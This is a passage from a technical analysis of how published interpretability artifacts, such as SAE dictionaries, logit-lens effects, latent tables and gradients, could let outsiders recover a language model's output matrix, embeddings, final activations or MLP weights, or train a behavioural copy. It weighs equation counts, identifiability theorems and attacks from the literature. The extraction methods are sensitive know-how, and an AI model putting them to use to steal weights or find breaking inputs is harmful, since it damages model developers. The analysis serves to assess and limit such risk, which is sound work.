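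The calculation works for an SAE at any point in the residual stream, as long as the effects come from the logit lens. If OpenAI had published the decoder of its GPT-4 SAE with logit-lens effects for every token, it would have revealed the output matrix, even though the SAE is only five sixths of the way through the model. Effects measured by changing a latent and running the model are different because they can also pass through later parts of the model. *Query Lens*, a paper on interpreting SAE latents, distinguishes these indirect effects from the direct effect. Only the final normalization lies between the last block and the output matrix, so measured effects come closest to Udᵢ in a final-layer dictionary. They would still vary from token to token, because the normalization divides by the length of the whole vector.

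Even if the decoder is withheld, publishing the full effects reveals the model's width and U up to an invertible matrix, because the columns of E span the same subspace as those of U. Carlini and colleagues needed queries to recover the same information. Since decoder directions have length one, the effects also lie on an ellipsoid. At a width of 2,304, determining that ellipsoid would take about 2.7 million latents, more than any SAE in the Gemma Scope suite has.

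Conversely, an outsider who has the decoder and has already recovered UG may be able to find G without a list of effects. If an enclave releases latent values on public text, the outsider can use the decoder to turn them into approximate final vectors, and can get the scores for the same text from an API that provides log probabilities. They could then find G by regression from little more than d tokens, apart from the SAE's errors.

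A developer could apply a secret rotation to the dictionary before exporting it. This wouldn't change the angles between latents, so the dictionary would remain useful for research. With full effects, however, an outsider would still recover UQᵀ, which predicts tokens as well as U does when the final vectors are in the same rotated coordinates. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that attention scores also stay the same when the activations and weights rotate together. The secret rotation would only make it harder to combine the recovered matrix with something exported in other coordinates, such as a dictionary from another site with its own secret rotation.

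### Short lists and rankings

Published descriptions of latents usually show only a few of the tokens that each latent promotes most. If a list gives the order but no numbers, and token a comes before token b for latent i, the outsider learns that

$$(u_a - u_b)\cdot d_i > 0$$

where u_a and u_b are rows of U. These inequalities can't determine U exactly, because doubling every entry leaves them all true, as do many small changes.

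Printed effect sizes give equations instead, but usually too few to determine a token's row of the output matrix. In Gemma 2 2B, that takes 2,304 equations. If each latent's page shows the effects on 20 tokens, a dictionary of 16,384 latents gives an average of 1.3 equations per token in the vocabulary, and one of 1,048,576 latents gives 82.

Short lists could reveal more to someone who already has UG. Each printed number, whichever token it belongs to, then gives an equation for the 5.3 million entries of G⁻¹, and 1,048,576 latents would give 21 million equations. If enough of these were independent and the printed numbers were precise enough, they would determine the whole output matrix.

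In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) studied APIs that rank the entire vocabulary but do not show probabilities. They replaced each score with the token's rank and repeated the singular-value calculation. For Pythia 70M, this approximately recovered the output matrix up to an invertible matrix, and using more rankings improved the result. The method assumes that the final vectors are roughly Gaussian, which is only loosely true.

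The copy is too inaccurate to reproduce the model's possible token rankings. A matrix with few columns can produce only a tiny fraction of all rankings, so the set of possible rankings is also a signature. This signature is very sensitive to the weights. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than 0.000122, none of the 100 full rankings tested was still possible. Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard.

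They recommend showing only the top of the ranking. For Pythia 70M, which has 50,304 vocabulary entries, lists of roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens are long enough to identify the model but too short to expose its output matrix. Lists of 10 or 20 promoted tokens are much shorter. But these limits apply to outsiders who don't know the vector behind each ranking, and a dictionary gives the direction behind every latent's list. The safe length could therefore be shorter for latents, which the experiments don't cover.

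### Tied embeddings and final vectors

Some models, like Gemma 2, have tied embeddings, which means they reuse the embedding matrix as the output matrix. According to *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026), the original transformer also had tied embeddings, and untying them gives large models more flexibility. In a tied model, recovering the output matrix also reveals the input embeddings. For Gemma 2 2B, this shared matrix would be 23 percent of the model's parameters.

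If the recovered matrix includes the gains, the d coordinates of every embedding are multiplied by the same d unknown factors. One accurately known embedding with no zero entries would be enough to find all the factors by division. A latent that responds to a single token, in an SAE trained before the first block, could provide a rough estimate of that embedding.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a model's output probabilities determine its final hidden vector h up to a linear transformation. Someone who also knows U can solve for h itself. With slightly more than d log probabilities per token from the API, they could obtain the activations after the last block, apart from their length, for any text they send. Keeping those activations inside an enclave would then do little to protect them. The last block's weights would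 still be hard to recover because its computation is nonlinear.

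## Nonlinear layers and the weights that stay undetermined

The MLP has 82 percent of the weights in a Gemma 2 2B block, and linear regression can't recover them. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input before the last matrix multiplies the result, so the unknown weights multiply one another in the equations that link the MLP's input to its output. Knowing the neurons' values as well makes the problem much easier.

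### When the neuron values are available

The strongest positive result is a theorem by Sarangi and colleagues about fully connected networks whose nonlinear function σ is one-to-one, analytic and not a polynomial. If the widest layer has n neurons, the activations at every layer for n + 1 inputs determine almost every such network.

The proof doubles as a method. If the vectors before and after layer i are x_{i−1} and x_i, then

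$$\sigma^{-1}(x_i) = W_i\,x_{i-1} + b_i$$

This is a system of linear equations for W_i and b_i. For example, take a neuron with two inputs that uses tanh, an S-shaped function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. Three inputs reveal the neuron's two weights and its constant:

| Input | Neuron's value | With tanh undone | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.462 | 0.5 | constant: 0.5 |
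| (1, 0) | 0.905 | 1.5 | first weight: 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | second weight: 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

An MLP's output doesn't determine the order or scale of its neurons, but this method recovers both because the recorded values are in the model's own order and units.

The outsider needs σ to be one-to-one to undo it. An analytic function has a power series around every point, so it has no kinks, and this makes unlucky coincidences among the weights rare. The last condition rules out functions whose outputs vary too little. If σ left its input unchanged, the activations of 9,216 neurons with inputs from a stream of width 2,304 would span only 2,304 of their 9,216 dimensions. The outsider could then not learn how the next matrix treats the other 6,912 from any amount of text.

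In general, fewer inputs than the theorem requires would not be enough to determine the weights. With only m inputs to a layer of m tanh neurons plus a constant, some direction is always at right angles to everything the outsider recorded. Adding any nonzero multiple of that direction to the next layer's weights leaves the recorded outputs unchanged but changes the network's outputs on other inputs.

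### Why transformers don't fit the theorem

The MLPs in Gemma and Qwen3 models are gated, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). Gemma uses GELU as its nonlinear function and Qwen3 uses SiLU. Both are analytic, but neither is one-to-one. GELU multiplies a number z by the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It turns both −0.25 and −1.5 into about −0.10, so an outsider who sees −0.10 can't tell which input produced it.

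For a plain MLP, this would be a minor difficulty. Every positive output of GELU comes from exactly one input, so the outsider could treat each neuron separately and use only the tokens on which it is positive. Without a constant, 2,304 such tokens would generally determine the neuron's reading vector. The same approach works for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a neuron that is positive on 1 percent of tokens, the outsider would need about 230,000 tokens of text.

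Gating is a more serious problem. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, g and u, and its value is

$$a(x) = \sigma(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

A product of 6 could be 2 × 3 or 1 × 6, so even undoing σ perfectly would not separate the two factors. If the enclave also exports both dot products, g·x and u·x, ordinary regression recovers g and u, because each dot product is a linear function of the input.

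But outsiders are unlikely to have any of these values, because the main SAE suites have no dictionary for the neurons inside an MLP.

Sarangi and colleagues also have a theorem for attention, but it covers only stacks of attention layers without MLPs or normalization. When an input is a single token, the attention proportion has to be 1, so the output depends linearly on the product of W_V and W_O. Once that product is known, the proportions can be worked out from longer inputs, and the logarithms of their ratios give the product of W_Q and W_K. For a stack with the width and number of heads of Gemma 2 2B, 39,169 suitably chosen inputs would be enough. The theorem determines what each layer computes, but not its four separate matrices.

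### Counting equations for one MLP

An outsider without neuron values may still have the MLP's inputs and outputs. The activation at the MLP site is the output, and subtracting it from the residual stream after the block gives the input. An enclave that released activations at these two sites for the same tokens would therefore release input-output pairs for the whole MLP.

In Gemma 2 2B, the three MLP matrices have 63,700,992 weights, and each paired token gives 2,304 equations, one for each entry of the output. Determining all the weights therefore takes at least

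$$\frac{63{,}700{,}992}{2{,}304} = 27{,}648$$

tokens, or roughly 20,000 words of English. That is three tokens per neuron, because each neuron has two reading vectors and one writing vector of width 2,304. An outsider who doesn't care about the scale of each neuron can manage with four tokens fewer. (The normalization before the MLP site also removes some information about the length of each output, which pushes the count up slightly.)

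This is a lower limit, and several things raise it. One is that the equations may contain less information than their number suggests. If an enclave exports latent values instead of activations, and 100 latents are active per token at 32 bits each, the output side of each token has at most 3,200 bits. Specifying the MLP's weights at 10.6 bits each takes 675 million bits, so the outsider would need about 211,000 tokens, nearly eight times the equation count. (This ignores whatever the dictionaries themselves reveal about the weights.)

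Rarely active neurons raise the number further. Suppose an outsider already knows everything about the MLP except one neuron's two reading vectors. These have 4,608 unknown entries, and each token on which the neuron is active gives one equation for them. If the neuron is active on 1 percent of tokens, the outsider needs about 460,000 tokens. On the other tokens, GELU returns a value near zero, which shows little more than that the neuron was off.

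Without neuron values, the general guarantee of Sarangi and colleagues requires about 127 million suitable inputs for the whole MLP, or 4,608 times the equation count. The theorem counts each input as one condition instead of 2,304, and it doubles the number of unknowns because, like Whitney's theorem, it compares pairs of weight settings. A typical MLP probably needs a number much closer to the equation count, but nobody has proved this.

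### When no number of equations is enough

ReLU networks show that equations can outnumber unknowns by any margin without settling the answer. Suppose an outsider tests a network on the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1. Three ReLU neurons can produce a small triangular bump between 0.1 and 0.3:

$$\text{ReLU}(x-0.1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.2) + \text{ReLU}(x-0.3)$$

This function is zero at all three test points, and so is a similar bump between 0.6 and 0.8. The two networks therefore agree on every test but compute different functions. Even a million test points can't identify a network of this kind, which has only ten parameters, because a narrower bump still fits between two neighboring points. Sarangi and colleagues use such bumps to prove that no finite set of inputs identifies every ReLU network from its outputs.

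This proof doesn't apply to GELU networks, because they have no kinks. But a GELU neuron with large reading weights behaves almost exactly like a ReLU neuron, so the difference between two networks with such neurons could be small enough to be lost to rounding. For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that is more useful in practice. With enough randomly drawn inputs, any network that matches the original on all of them is probably close to it on average over similar inputs. The number of inputs needed grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters, and knowing the hidden activations as well divides that number by roughly the number of layers.

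### Directions the inputs never use

The equation count and the theorems assume, as linear regression does, that inputs vary in every direction. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), a note by an independent researcher, shows how many weights in a toy network can remain undetermined when this assumption fails.

The network has a stream of width 64, but its inputs fill only 8 of those dimensions. An MLP with 32 tanh neurons reads the stream and adds its output to it, and a normalization step follows. The reading matrix has 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights. Of its degrees of freedom, 32 × 56 = 1,792, or 87.5 percent, act only on the 56 directions that the inputs never use. Khilar made a large change to this part of the matrix, and the outputs stayed the same to about 14 decimal places.

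The number of neurons is undetermined too. Khilar gave a 32-neuron network two more neurons with the same reading vector and opposite writing vectors. They canceled each other out on every input, so the network's outputs didn't change. At best, an outsider can find the smallest network that explains the observations.

Khilar also found that the final vectors don't determine the coordinates of the inputs, because any invertible mixture of the 8 input dimensions produces the same set of final vectors. This limit applies to an attacker who has only those vectors, as in the attack that Carlini and colleagues used on the output matrix. Someone with paired activations also knows the inputs, which fixes their coordinates but leaves the unused directions and the extra neurons undetermined.

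Khilar argues that these freedoms explain why that attack has not gone past the output matrix. That may be true of the toy network, but the 87.5 percent figure comes from the choice of 8 dimensions out of 64, and real residual streams use far more of their width. If the input to one of GPT-2 small's MLPs filled 757 of 768 dimensions, as the model's final vectors did in the attack, only about 1.4 percent of the reading matrix would be free. Khilar leaves open whether anyone can prove a comparable limit for realistic models.

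Directions in which activations vary little are a more likely problem in practice, and they also make linear regression unreliable. SAE reconstructions give an outsider even less information about these directions, because reconstructing them accurately barely lowers the SAE's training loss.

### Finding the solution

Even when only one set of weights fits, it can be hard to find. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to imitate an existing one. Networks of the same size as the original got stuck at solutions that fitted poorly. Those with four times as many neurons reliably reached an almost perfect fit, but their weights were hard to interpret because several neurons could together reproduce one original neuron or cancel each other out.

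Martinelli and colleagues separated the original neurons from the extra ones by training several wide copies and grouping the reading vectors that appeared in all of them. These vectors belonged to the original network, up to a sign or scale that depends on the nonlinear function. The method recovered small trained networks and their layer sizes, with less than 10 percent too many neurons. It works with GELU and SiLU, but the researchers know of no recovery method shown to work at large scale.

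Researchers already do something similar with transcoders. The 256,000-latent transcoder in which Shabalin and Piotrowski found close matches for most neurons is 25 times as wide as the MLP it imitates. But a transcoder can use only a few latents at a time and never fits the MLP perfectly, so Martinelli and colleagues' reasons for expecting the original neurons to reappear don't apply directly. Some of its recurring latents may not correspond to any of the original neurons.

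An attacker who can choose the MLP's inputs has better options. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* proposes a method for gated MLPs that compares the responses to an input x and its opposite, −x. For both GELU and SiLU, σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so for a single neuron

$$a(x) + a(-x) = (g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)$$

Adding the two responses removes the nonlinear function and leaves a simple product. This helps only if the attacker can feed arbitrary vectors to the MLP, because ordinary text almost never produces exactly opposite vectors. An enclave that lets researchers overwrite an activation and record the result would allow this, but a file of recorded activations would not.

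Low precision also makes weights harder to recover. Several earlier attacks recovered ReLU networks by locating the exact inputs at which each neuron switches on. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that these attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple networks, so they don't carry over to the larger 16-bit models it studied. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) reconstructs networks from partly recovered weights, but several of its steps still use hidden activations, gradients or true weights from earlier layers that a normal user couldn't get.

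### Recovery from gradients

A gradient shows how much an output would change if each input changed slightly. It can reveal much more about a network than the output does. For a linear function f(x) = w · x, the gradient at any point is w, so one gradient is enough to recover all the weights.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this to networks with one layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its gradient stays constant. When one neuron switches, the gradient changes by that neuron's contribution alone. Milli and colleagues pick a random line through the input space and use binary search to find each point where the gradient jumps.

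The two-neuron layer A from earlier works the same way, except that it has two outputs, so its gradients form a matrix. One neuron reads (1, 1) and writes (3, 0), while the other reads (1, −1) and writes (0, 2). At (2, 1) both are on, but at (1, 2) the second is off. The difference between the two gradient matrices is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

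This gives the reading and writing vectors of the neuron that switched, up to scale. A neuron with reading vector (−1, 1) that switched off instead of on would produce the same difference, so the outsider also needs the layer's outputs. The output at (2, 1) is (9, 2) and would be (9, 0) if the neuron were off, so the neuron is on there.

For a network with h neurons and d inputs, Milli and colleagues' method needs on the order of h log h gradients and outputs, regardless of d. This is close to the minimum, since the network has about dh weights and each gradient gives d numbers. With outputs alone, the method needs about d times as many queries.

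Their proof assumes that the neurons' reading vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more neurons than dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has four times as many neurons as dimensions. The proof uses this assumption only to determine the signs, so the search for jumps doesn't depend on it. But that search works only if the gradient changes abruptly, and the gradients of GELU and SiLU neurons change smoothly.

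Interpretability researchers often use gradients to estimate how much each latent affects a later quantity s. To first order, the effect per unit of latent i is d_i · ∇s, where d_i is its decoder direction and ∇s is the gradient of s with respect to the activation. If an enclave exports these effects for every latent, anyone with the decoder can solve for ∇s, just as they can solve for the output matrix from logit-lens effects.

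The same applies to effects between latents on either side of an MLP. For one token, a full table of these effects would reveal the MLP's entire gradient matrix, which has 2,304 × 2,304 entries. By counting alone, 12 tokens would give as many numbers as the MLP has weights, compared with 27,648 tokens for paired activations. A table restricted to 100 active latents on each side has 10,000 numbers, so it would take about 6,400 tokens to match the number of weights. Nobody appears to have tried to recover an MLP this way, and the earlier warnings about counting equations still apply. But the comparison suggests that tables of effects between latents need closer review than files of latent values.

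### Copying behavior without the weights

Milli and colleagues also ran experiments on larger networks, where they no longer tried to recover weights. They trained a new image classifier to match the original's outputs, either alone or together with its gradients, and measured the copy's accuracy.

| Original network | Accuracy of the copy | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
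| One layer, handwritten digits | same as the original | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 95% | 10 | 1,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, small photographs | 75% | about a tenth as many | |

Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference. Gradients also helped when the queries were random noise. A copy of the digit classifier trained with gradients from 10 noise images reached 84 percent accuracy, while one trained on 10,000 noise images without gradients reached only 71 percent. The advantage of gradients was smaller when the copy was a simpler kind of network than the original.

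Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed later work, including 13 studies that copied models using explanations. Exact recovery has succeeded mostly for simple models. Besides the ReLU networks of Milli and colleagues, the survey lists linear classifiers, decision trees and random forests, which attackers recovered from counterfactuals (nearby inputs that would have changed the model's decision). For deep networks, the studies report copies that behave similarly to the original. MEGEX, for example, used gradients to copy an image classifier without any of its training data. The copy reached 81 percent accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while an earlier method without gradients took 20 million.

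*Extraction meets Distillation* points out that a copy can behave well without having the right weights. Recovering many correct weight directions doesn't necessarily produce a working model either. Even if a transcoder's dictionary contains close copies of most neurons' writing vectors, an outsider still has to find out when each neuron is active and how strongly before they can build a replacement MLP.

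A transcoder can reproduce much of an MLP's output without copying its weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski found low similarity between the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP, which means that the two respond quite differently to small changes in their input. Someone copying the MLP could also train on gradients, as Milli and colleagues did, to reduce this difference.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard conditions, models with identical behavior have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Under those conditions, if a copy's predictions matched the original's exactly, a final-layer dictionary for the original would also describe the copy after a change of coordinates. The two models could still have completely different weights in earlier layers and different numbers of neurons.

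A close copy may be as useful as the weights to a competitor who wants a model that performs as well. Recovering the weights matters more to someone who wants to reproduce the model's behavior on unusual inputs or find its vulnerabilities. For that person, the directions that ordinary text never uses are important, because two models that agree on all ordinary text could respond differently to an input designed to break one of them.

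A competitor can already train a copy on a closed model's answers, so the risk from a dictionary is the extra help it gives beyond those answers. To measure this, Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation, at the same number of queries. None of the 13 copying studies tested a language model, and none used an explanatory model that the developer had published as a file. They used explanations of individual inputs, which a developer can limit or stop providing, whereas a published dictionary remains available as long as anyone keeps a copy.
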